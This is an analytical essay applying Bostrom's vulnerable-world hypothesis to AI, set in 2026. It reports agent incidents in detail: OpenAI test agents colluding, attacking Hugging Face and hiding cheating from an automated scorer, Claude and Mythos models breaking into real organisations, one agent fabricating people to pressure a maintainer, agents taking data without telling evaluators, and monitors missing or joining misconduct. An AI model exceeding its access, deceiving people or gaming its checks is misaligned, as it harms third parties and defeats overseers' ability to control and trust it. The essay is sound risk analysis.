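However, skill seems to be becoming less necessary. When a software maker fixes a flaw, people who have not installed the update remain exposed, but attacking them used to require scarce specialists. Anthropic writes that this bottleneck "has largely fallen away". Mythos Preview produced working attack programs for 8 of 18 recent security fixes to the Firefox browser. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had done the same for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Professional researchers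 ran both tests, so specialists were still involved. Criminals are interested too. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions.

### How near each field is to a Type-1 vulnerability

In biology, one release of the wrong pathogen could devastate civilization. The world would be vulnerable in this way only if someone found a pathogen that deadly and many people could make it. CB-2 roughly measures how much AI helps with the first condition, and CB-1 how much it helps with the second. Neither condition seems to hold yet. In the best laboratory study, AI helped beginners modestly, but the models tested are now more than a year old. Anthropic treats its latest models as dangerous in the hands of people with basic training,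 but its evidence comes from plans and test questions rather than laboratory work.

The risk from skilled groups is closer. If AI tripled the chance that a specialist's attack succeeds, the chance of an incident within ten years in the earlier illustration with 30,000 specialists would rise from 3 percent to nearly 9 percent. That risk would be serious enough to justify strict safeguards, but it falls well short of making devastation "extremely likely". Progress toward CB-2 could also make CB-1 more dangerous, even if models became no better at teaching beginners. If a skilled group designed a new pathogen and the instructions leaked, later attackers would need much less skill than the designers.

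The ability to carry out computer attacks is spreading much faster, but each attack does far less damage. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If each successful intrusion cost its victims $10 million, an illustrative figure, halving world output would take about 6 million intrusions a year, sustained for over a decade to meet Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation. Even a tenfold increase in what skilled groups can do would probably leave the world far from that. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws, and once they have written a fix, copying it costs almost nothing, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute.

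This calculation's weakest assumption is that intrusions are separate events. Banks, hospitals and power companies share software, so a single flaw could disable many of them at once. The damage could also be physical, which makes AISI's second simulation more worrying than the first, even though the second had no defenders. A Type-1 cyber vulnerability would probably require this kind of failure, with many essential services down for so long that people could not get food, water or medical care. None of the tests or attacks described here came close to that. A person also chose the target in all of them, and AI agents that attack without instruction would add to the possible attackers.

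## AI agents as actors that can cause harm on their own

Bostrom assumes that the actors who might misuse a technology have human motives. AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, can now take harmful actions too, and some of what is true of people isn't true of them.

The number of AI agents can grow very quickly, whereas training a virologist takes years. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026 for experiments on a single cybersecurity test. The number of agents is limited by how much computing power someone will pay for. Whoever runs the agents can also stop them within minutes.

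An agent working on a test has little that punishment could take away, since its run will end anyway. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the same investigation, describes how agents recruited "sacrificial" ones, which ended their own runs to gather information for the group. The prospect of detection influenced the agents without restraining them. They expected an automated scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they worked on hiding the cheating. (An agent's expectations and motives here are whatever appears in the reasoning it writes out while working, which may not fully explain its behavior.)

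A human fraudster might do the same, so this is only weak evidence that agents are harder to deter. The law can still punish companies that run agents carelessly, and developers can retrain a model, which changes every later copy.

An agent can also cause harm without intending it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that extra resources or freedom of action can help a system complete many kinds of tasks, although it doesn't follow that every capable system will seek them. Type-1 reasoning is partly reassuring about people because so few of them want to destroy a city, but agents with a difficult task are far more common. However, a mass murderer tries to maximize deaths, while an agent trying to get a test answer causes harm only as a side effect. Adding agents to the population should therefore make incidents more frequent but, on average, less severe.

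### Orders, overreach and harmful aims

Existing theory covers an AI agent that carries out a harmful order, because the actor willing to cause harm is still a person, whom the threat of punishment may deter. When a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code for espionage, the AI did most of the work, but the group chose the targets.

An agent can also overstep while pursuing an ordinary task. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). For these cases, the incident formula should count agent runs instead of people, and the rate of attempts depends on how hard the task is, what the agent can access and how clearly its instructions set limits. As with the unilateralist's curse, harm can occur without anyone involved wanting it.

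An agent with harmful aims of its own would be the closest equivalent of the apocalyptic residual. Training might produce a model whose goals conflict with human survival, and every copy of it would share them. None of the 2026 incidents described below is clear evidence of such a model. But an agent with harmful aims would have reason to behave well while people were watching, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a simpler machine.

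Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, likewise distinguish "pure malfunctions" from misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from those its developers intended. They argue that malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if someone solved the problem of misalignment.

### A thousand copies of one model

People differ, so one person's decision to attack is weak evidence of what the next person will do. But copies of an AI model share the same weights, or trained parameters, so a flaw in the weights is present in all of them.

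Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1 percent chance of misbehaving badly. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one agent misbehaves is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is only 0.1 percent, but all 1,000 agents misbehave together. The expected number of misbehaving agents is one in both cases.

The table also includes an intermediate case, in which half of each agent's risk comes from a flaw that would affect every copy at once and the other half is independent across agents.

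| Relation between the agents' failures | Chance that at least one misbehaves | Chance that ten or more misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | about 1 in 9 million |
| Half the risk shared | 39% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

If a single agent can cause a disaster, independent failures are much more dangerous than correlated ones. But a disaster that takes ten agents acting together is more than 9,000 times as likely if their failures are perfectly correlated as it is if they are independent.

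When agents' failures are correlated, there are also fewer small incidents to warn of a problem. A company might launch a thousand agents every day, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving. If the failures were independent, at least one agent would misbehave on nearly two days out of three, and the company could look for the cause. With perfect correlation, it would wait nearly three years on average for its first incident, which would involve all thousand agents.

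Shared weights also help the developer, because testing one copy provides evidence about all the others and one correction fixes every copy the developer controls. But the test has to recreate the circumstances that trigger the flaw. The 0.1 percent partly reflects how often agents meet those circumstances, so agents all given the same impossible task may fail together even if failures are rare in ordinary work.

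### The attack on Hugging Face

In the July test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

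OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. By July 19 they had taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

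The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI says that one of the main reasons for the attack was to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Either way, the attack gained them nothing. Most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, and they kept going because they wrongly thought that the scorer would also check how they had found it. Adrien Carreira, an employee of Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, helped write the company's technical report. He says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

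Several causes made so many agents behave alike. Most of the activity came from one internal research model, so most of the agents had the same weights. They also faced similar problems. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 percent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were impossible. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

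The behavior then spread through the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognized it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Greenblatt estimates that a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Agents with different weights can therefore fail together if they act on one another's messages. The thousand-agent calculation omits this effect, which could turn one agent's error into a collective one.

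The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. There was so much material that they also had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable" AI agents.

### Agents that mistook reality for a test

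After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models were instructed to break into fictional companies and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

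Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. An internal research model broke into a third organization but stopped on its own after concluding that the target was real. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

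Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It found no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal in any of the runs. The mistaken belief explains a good deal, but in all four Opus 4.7 runs the model eventually recognized that the company was real, and this never led it to stop. These four runs are also a small real example of correlation, since the same model made the same bad choice in the same situation each time.

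The incidents in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) are harder to explain by a wrong belief about internet access, because the institute had deliberately given the agents that access. It asked them to break into a simulated network, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, it found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

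In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the maintainer incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instruction.

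AISI attributes the behavior to persistence at a difficult task. Errors in the instructions sometimes made the task look impossible to solve legitimately, but in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's own review, published in October, suggests that knowing might not have stopped it. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic says that its newer models are less likely to act this way.

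The two sets of tests give very different rates. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 and the other five models in none of 44. In Anthropic's review the rate was 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI counted attempts as well as successful intrusions, and its agents had internet access by design, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But a gap this large suggests that the rate of misbehavior depends on the model, the task and the access that people give it.

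### Incidents outside the hacking tests

Some agents overstepped on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. The Associated Press reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while generating and performing sample tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police site marked as spam. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal that held no personal information.

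OpenAI disclosed four more cases in October and rated two of them "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (Financiarul, 2026), a Romanian news report, gives details. One agent, asked to look for public information, entered an organization's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data, and didn't tell its evaluators. Another took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first blocked it. It expressed doubts several times in its written reasoning about whether this was ethical, but carried on.

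All four cases happened in June, but OpenAI found three of them only in August or September. Its list of such incidents had reached 19. A broader count of reported incidents by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The earlier peak was 10.5 a day in March. Publicity after the Hugging Face attack may explain part of the rise, since people report more incidents when they are looking for them.

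### Whether agents could multiply without permission

So far the number of agents has depended on people who pay to run them. An agent that could copy itself would remove that limit, but it would need its own weights, a computer to run them on, a way to buy or seize more computing power, and a way to survive attempts to delete it.

Agents in the 2026 incidents showed pieces of these abilities:

- Money and accounts: Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed each time, though it managed to open an email account without one. In June a GPT-5.6 Sol model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided and spent from it, as Financiarul reports.
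- Computing power: researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noted in December 2025 that agents had attempted unauthorized cryptocurrency mining, according to Hindustan Times. In July OpenAI's agents gained control of one of the company's research clusters.
- Survival: the agent that downloaded the 147,451 rows kept its access even after someone reversed its changes to the system.
- Weights: Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out of the company's systems in the three incidents.

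This evidence comes from different models in different runs, and no single agent completed all the steps. The incidents weren't tests of self-replication, so they don't show how often an agent would succeed at each step if it tried, or whether one could complete them all in sequence. Stealing a leading model's weights would probably be the hardest step. An agent based on an open-weight model could skip that step, but it would be less capable than the best closed models.

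Agents would also have to copy themselves faster than people remove them. If each copy makes an average of r further copies before someone shuts it down, and r is less than 1, the population dies out. One escaped agent then leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) copies in total, including itself, or 10 at r = 0.9. At r = 1.1, the expected number in the hundredth generation is about 14,000. We could therefore learn little about the danger from a successful copy in a laboratory without some idea of how quickly people find and delete copies.

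### How worried the incidents should make us

A skeptic can say that nearly all these agents were in their developers' or evaluators' own tests, often with safeguards switched off, and that the damage was small. The Associated Press notes that industry critics blame many of the incidents on the companies' poor security. The incidents so far look like "deviations" on Stix and colleagues' scale, which cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of a national-level event. The next category is "bounded" loss of control, meaning great damage that people can contain only with difficulty.

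The skeptic is right about the damage, since the victims in 2026 lost mainly data and credentials. At the rate Anthropic found, it would take about 140 billion agent runs like the ones it reviewed to produce the 6 million intrusions a year that halved world output in the earlier illustration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step from a local failure to a global catastrophe needs its own evidence. The incidents are evidence for the early steps, in which an agent crosses a boundary and affects real systems. They provide little evidence on whether the harm could spread widely or whether people would fail to stop it.

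The objection about test conditions is weaker. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. This is plausible, but OpenAI expects open-source models, whose users can remove the safeguards, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The permissive conditions of the tests would then be ordinary. The agents also had limited access in the tests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns in Hindustan Times that similar events could easily happen in financial markets. A failure there could cost more even if the agents were no more capable.

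The problem also remains if poor security was to blame, because people will keep making configuration errors, and a world that is safe only while nobody makes one is not very safe. But if carelessness caused much of the trouble, better practice should prevent much of it. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of its first alert, and clearer instructions might have prevented some of Anthropic's incidents.

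People who run AI agents can record everything an agent does, read its reasoning and stop every copy at once, which police can't do with human suspects. In 2026 they often used these abilities late. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, 11 days after its agents rebuilt their message board. In July, Anthropic found an intrusion that dated from April.

Defenders can also run agents, which work as fast as the attackers do. Automated security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package from the public registry after about an hour. But one of the 15 systems it ran on was an automated scanner that installed the package to check it.

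Using AI to watch AI has the same weakness. In the hospital case, the model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag its unauthorized behavior. Financiarul reports that in an incident on October 6, the model assigned to do the checking tried to upload fraudulent reports of a test's results. A monitor that misses 1 percent of bad actions reduces the number that go unnoticed a hundredfold, provided that its mistakes are independent of the agent's. If the two share weights, the monitor may miss the same actions that the agent wrongly treats as acceptable.

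## Whether AI fits the picture of a single dangerous draw

The companies behind these incidents train their models in stages, test them, and sometimes switch them off. By contrast, the basic version of Bostrom's urn metaphor assumes that nobody knows a ball's color before the draw, each draw is a single event, one draw doesn't affect another, and nobody can put a ball back. AI departs from all four assumptions to some extent. How much this matters depends on which of Bostrom's conclusions rely on them.

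### Knowing the color in advance

Bostrom concedes that steering research toward safer technologies makes no sense if "the color of each ball comes as a complete surprise." He therefore gives the balls textures that correlate with their colors. His example of a rough, and so probably dangerous, ball is laser isotope separation, a cheaper way to enrich uranium that would obviously help bomb makers.

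AI developers can examine a model quite closely before releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, two governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that broadly unlocks what the safeguards block. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found faults in September. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes a model that deceived more than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

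Such tests mostly come after training, however, and a model can act before they are finished. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* recounts a September 20 incident in which a different model, still in training and supposed to work offline, exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Whether developers know the ball's color in advance therefore depends on what counts as the draw. The public can't misuse a model before its release, so for misuse the draw is the release, and developers know a good deal about the model by then. An agent that acts on its own can do so during training, so the draw is the training run, when developers know much less.

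Tests can also miss problems. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government was reviewing a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around its safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. More fundamentally, nobody can foresee all of an invention's long-run effects, as Tabarrok illustrated with quantum mechanics. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives a second example, the von Neumann architecture, the design behind most computers since the 1940s. If AI killed billions of people, that architecture would turn out to have been a black ball, and no test of an early computer could have revealed the danger.

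Imperfect tests can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but only if nearly everyone uses them. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 new models would cause a catastrophe if released, and that developers release 100 models without testing them. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5 percent. If every developer runs tests that catch nine in ten dangerous models, the chance falls to 1 percent. If the developers of ten of the 100 models skip the tests, it rises to 1.9 percent, and those ten account for more than half the risk. Bostrom's image of many prospectors reaching into the urn at once is therefore an important correction to the picture of a single draw, since one developer may avoid a rough-textured ball that another then draws.

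### Versions instead of a single draw

Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, and said more models would follow soon. It is hard to say which of these would be the single dangerous draw. One could as easily choose the training method they share or the chips they run on.

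A version can also be better than the one before it in some ways and worse in others, so a single shade of gray cannot describe it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. According to Mint, OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorized. OpenAI rated the released GPT-6 Astra "critical" in cybersecurity. In simulations, AISI found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on.

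Bostrom's argument allows for gradual change better than his metaphor does. He expects that some black balls will at first need specialists and special equipment, and that several years may pass before an average person can use them. His formal statement refers to "a set of capabilities" that humanity will attain "at some point", not to a draw, and a set of capabilities can arrive gradually.

A defender of the urn can add that a gradual rise may cross a dangerous threshold unnoticed. Suppose that better and more widely available models double the expected number of civilization-devastating attacks every year, starting from 0.01. If attacks are independent, as in the earlier incident formula, the figures are as follows.

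| Year | Expected attacks | Chance of an attack that year | Chance of no attack so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 4% | 93% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 15% | 73% |
| 6 | 0.32 | 27% | 53% |
| 7 | 0.64 | 47% | 28% |
| 8 | 1.28 | 72% | 8% |

The danger doubles each year, so no single year stands out. The world will more likely than not get through six years without an attack, but it then faces a 47 percent chance of one in the seventh. People who judged the danger by the lack of attacks would make the same mistake as Taleb's turkey. In hindsight, they might say that the black ball was drawn in year four or five, though the danger doubled then just as it did in every other year.

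The illustration leaves out every other kind of warning. Failed attempts and smaller attacks should also become more common, and developers can measure what their models can do. A gradual rise is therefore much easier to anticipate than a surprise draw, as long as somebody is measuring the right thing and has decided beforehand what level is unacceptable. Setting that limit may be harder than choosing what to measure, because an ability that doubles each year never looks very different from what people have already learned to live with.

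### Taking a model back

Access to an AI model can sometimes be withdrawn quickly, even though, as Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic received a US export-control order that covered only foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer that day. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic's complaint that this meant recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In the easy nukes scenario, no government could have recalled the glass and batteries needed to make the weapons in an evening.

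The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the concern was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. On June 30 it announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had already gone back to a limited set of American organizations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) calls Fable 5 essentially a locked-down version of Mythos 5. A company that hosts a model can thus sell it to the public in one form, reserve another for vetted users, and tighten either one later, none of which has an equivalent in the urn metaphor.

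But the episode shows how little a withdrawal may achieve. Anthropic kept the models, and the knowledge of how to train them remained. Free Press Journal reports that in Anthropic's own tests, weaker models such as Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5 found the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the nineteen-day suspension gave almost no protection against the technique that prompted it. Withdrawing a model removes only the abilities that other available models lack. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, even a permanent withdrawal would probably not keep an ability out of circulation for long.

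Withdrawals are also disruptive. Anthropic said its safeguards were already so strict that many users complained, and that probably no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if governments recalled every model with a narrow flaw of this kind, hardly anyone could release a new one. Switching off a model will also become harder as hospitals and banks come to depend on it.

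Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was easier for OpenAI because no customer had started using it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that any decision about safety involves a trade-off. OpenAI still had three other new models to offer, so the decision is only modest evidence that a company would give up something its business depended on.

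None of this applies to a model whose weights are public. Suppose ten developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of publishing its weights. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one does. The developers that haven't published can still withdraw their models, but the ability stays publicly available. So Bostrom's claim that a ball can't be put back in the urn holds for the world as soon as one developer publishes. The release leads to catastrophe only if the ability is dangerous enough and protection doesn't arrive in time.

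### Balls tied to other balls

Tabarrok points out that the simple urn is inconsistent with Bostrom's account of vulnerabilities that open and close. If one invention can protect against another, a ball's color depends on which balls came out before it. Easy nukes would be black in our world but might be gray in a world that already had a cheap defense against nuclear explosions. Likewise, an engineered virus is less dangerous if fast, effective vaccines already exist.

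Bostrom changes the urn metaphor in two ways that address part of this. He ties some of the balls together with strings or elastic bands, so that pulling on one drags others along. He also makes the urn "highly tubular", because some inventions have to come before others. He remarks that we are unlikely to find a society with jet planes and flint axes.

AI is connected to an unusual number of other inventions. It can help people make new ones and change how dangerous older ones are. Bostrom mentions an example of the second effect in a note, citing work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. Advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI and drones make it easier to find the weapons a country would need for a second strike, which particularly threatens countries with small, unsophisticated arsenals. Nuclear weapons could thus become more dangerous eighty years after their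 invention, even if nobody built a better bomb.

As a research tool, AI is more like a better hand for drawing balls from the urn than another ball. If it let people make ten times as many inventions a year, and the small risk per invention stayed the same, the annual risk would be about ten times as high. Protective inventions would also arrive faster, so the net effect depends on whether they come before the dangerous ones. AI can also help people make inventions that they would not otherwise have made for decades. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is meant to cover one such case, the development of new biological weapons.

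The urn may describe some of the things AI helps people invent better than it describes AI itself. For example, the black ball might be a pathogen that AI helped someone create. A recipe for such a pathogen would fit the simple urn quite well, because someone could find it suddenly and post it online in a minute, and nobody could take it back.

### Which type of vulnerability AI could create

AI doesn't belong to just one of Bostrom's types because it is connected to so many other technologies. Misuse by terrorists or criminals would be a Type-1 vulnerability. A model usually makes such misuse easier, while the destruction comes through something else, such as a virus or a power grid. This is why the evidence on how much AI helps attackers differs so much between biology and hacking.

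In a note, Bostrom classes a race to build machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as a Type-2a danger. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Bostrom cites a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and others.

Even a developer who cares only about safety might launch too early, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leader thinks that launching now carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that another year of work would reduce this to 2 percent. A rival might launch during that year at a risk of 20 percent, and the first launch determines the outcome. If the leader thinks the rival has a probability p of launching first, waiting carries a risk of 0.02 + 0.18p, which exceeds 10 percent when p is above about 44 percent. The leader then launches, and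 the world faces a 10 percent risk instead of the 2 percent it would have faced if both had waited. The rival may be making the same calculation, believing that the leader's launch would be more dangerous than its own.

This helps explain why the heads of rival companies might ask for a slowdown that none of them would make alone. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Their agreement is consistent with each feeling trapped in a race, but also with wanting to look responsible.

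In another note, Bostrom describes a more unpleasant Type-2a case. Rulers today rarely gain by killing a large part of their own population, because it provokes revolts and wrecks the economy. A centralized AI police force and robot workers could remove both obstacles. Bostrom adds that the same technology would probably weaken the motive, since the police force could keep the ruler in power without mass killing and automation would leave plenty of wealth to share. This would not weaken the motive of rulers who kill out of hatred.

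Loss of control over an AI system resembles a Type-0 vulnerability, which Bostrom describes in a note as the limiting case of Type-1, where devastation requires no ill-intentioned actors. But Type-0 also requires a hidden risk that even well-coordinated actors would have run, and loss of control is hardly hidden. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces warnings about machines dominating humanity back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950. If developers lost control of a system they had rushed out for fear of a competitor, the disaster would belong under Type-2a.

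A single worldwide AI project with no competitors could still overlook a specific hidden flaw, which would be a true Type-0 case. Such cases are probably rarer than people assume when they call a loss of control an accident. Bostrom doubts that even the strangelet experiment is a pure case, because nations compete for prestige in physics. Nations and companies compete much harder over AI.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

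Type-2b, in which many small harms add up, fits the urn metaphor worst. Kasirzadeh's paper is the most developed account of how AI might cause a disaster of roughly this kind. It contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal incompatible with human survival. The philosopher Toby Ord describes existential catastrophe in general this way, as "a single decisive event". On the accumulative hypothesis, a long series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some trigger, perhaps a minor one, causes an irreversible collapse.

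Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. Something small goes wrong, the effects spread through connected systems, feedback amplifies them, and past some threshold the whole changes abruptly. For example, a trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets, and a single power station's failure can spread through a grid. Climate change is the closest parallel among global threats, because emissions that hardly matter individually have an enormous combined effect. Recoveries can hide the trend, since each crisis seems to pass while society becomes a little more fragile.

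Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 with several problems, none of which would end civilization alone. Fake material has polluted public debate so badly that people can hardly reason together, and each successful manipulation makes its victims easier to manipulate again. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments increase surveillance, and when citizens resist, they increase it further. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared.

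Only part of this story fits Bostrom's Type-2b. Companies that automate jobs to save money fit it well, since each does a little damage for an ordinary reason. The criminals who attack power grids and the private laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens are closer to Type-1. A single accumulative disaster could involve several types at once, because the accumulative hypothesis describes how harm unfolds over time, while Bostrom's types describe who causes it and why.

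The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, as easy nukes does for its own kind of disaster, but not that it is probable. Kasirzadeh expressly leaves open how to determine the critical thresholds, which we would need to know to tell dangerous accumulation from ordinary trouble. The pathogens also weaken the example, because a deadly enough release would be a decisive event by itself.

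Bostrom's threshold is lower than Kasirzadeh's because it doesn't require permanent damage, so a slow decline could count as devastation even if people eventually recovered. The decline would still have to be extreme. World output would have to shrink by about 7 percent a year to halve in ten years, and then stay down for more than another decade. Each year's fall would be nearly half the total drop in the Great Depression. Small harms from AI seem unlikely to do this unless they also make a sudden shock much worse, as they do with the triggering event in Kasirzadeh's account.

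### What remains without the urn

The formal hypothesis doesn't depend on the urn metaphor, because it refers only to capabilities and the semi-anarchic default condition. The incident arithmetic also works without the urn, since each of its factors can rise smoothly. Bostrom's types of vulnerability concern actors and incentives, so they don't require a draw either, though AI can fall under several of them at once.

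A society that can see a danger growing may act before it becomes extreme, so disaster is not inevitable, contrary to what the urn metaphor suggests. The long record of safe inventions, which was weak evidence anyway, also cannot be used to estimate AI's risk, because AI is not another draw from the same urn. It speeds up other inventions and changes the danger of old ones.

AI most changes the argument for building protection in advance. Bostrom says that, in some scenarios, worldwide surveillance would have to exist before anyone invents the dangerous technology. This is most persuasive when the invention is a complete surprise, because protection against an unknown danger has to cover almost everything. AI gives more notice. When developers can see a particular ability approaching, governments and companies can prepare for it, for example by checking orders of synthetic DNA before biological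 skills spread. But the notice may be short, since it lasts only until someone publishes a capable enough model, and it doesn't help against abilities nobody thought to test for.

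## Slowing, steering or speeding up invention

People who foresee a dangerous capability can try to change when it arrives or what arrives before it. They could stop all invention, slow only the dangerous research, or speed up invention in the hope of developing protections sooner. Which option makes the world safer depends largely on whether danger builds up over time or comes with each new invention.

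### Why not simply stop

Bostrom counts a complete halt to technological development as an existential catastrophe because he uses the term for any permanent loss of humanity's potential, including "permanent stagnation". His definition of technology covers institutions and ideas, so a halt would also end work on better treaties and safer laboratories.

A halt would also leave the world with the dangers it already has. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a shock that returns the world to the conditions of 1924. The yearly risk of catastrophe may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization of the past century again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of the repetitions would presumably end in disaster. Even at a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, a civilization has only a 37 percent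 chance of lasting a thousand years.

### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. This doesn't require preventing any invention forever. Even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, they can still influence which ones come first, and it is better, for example, to have a vaccine before the pathogen it protects against.

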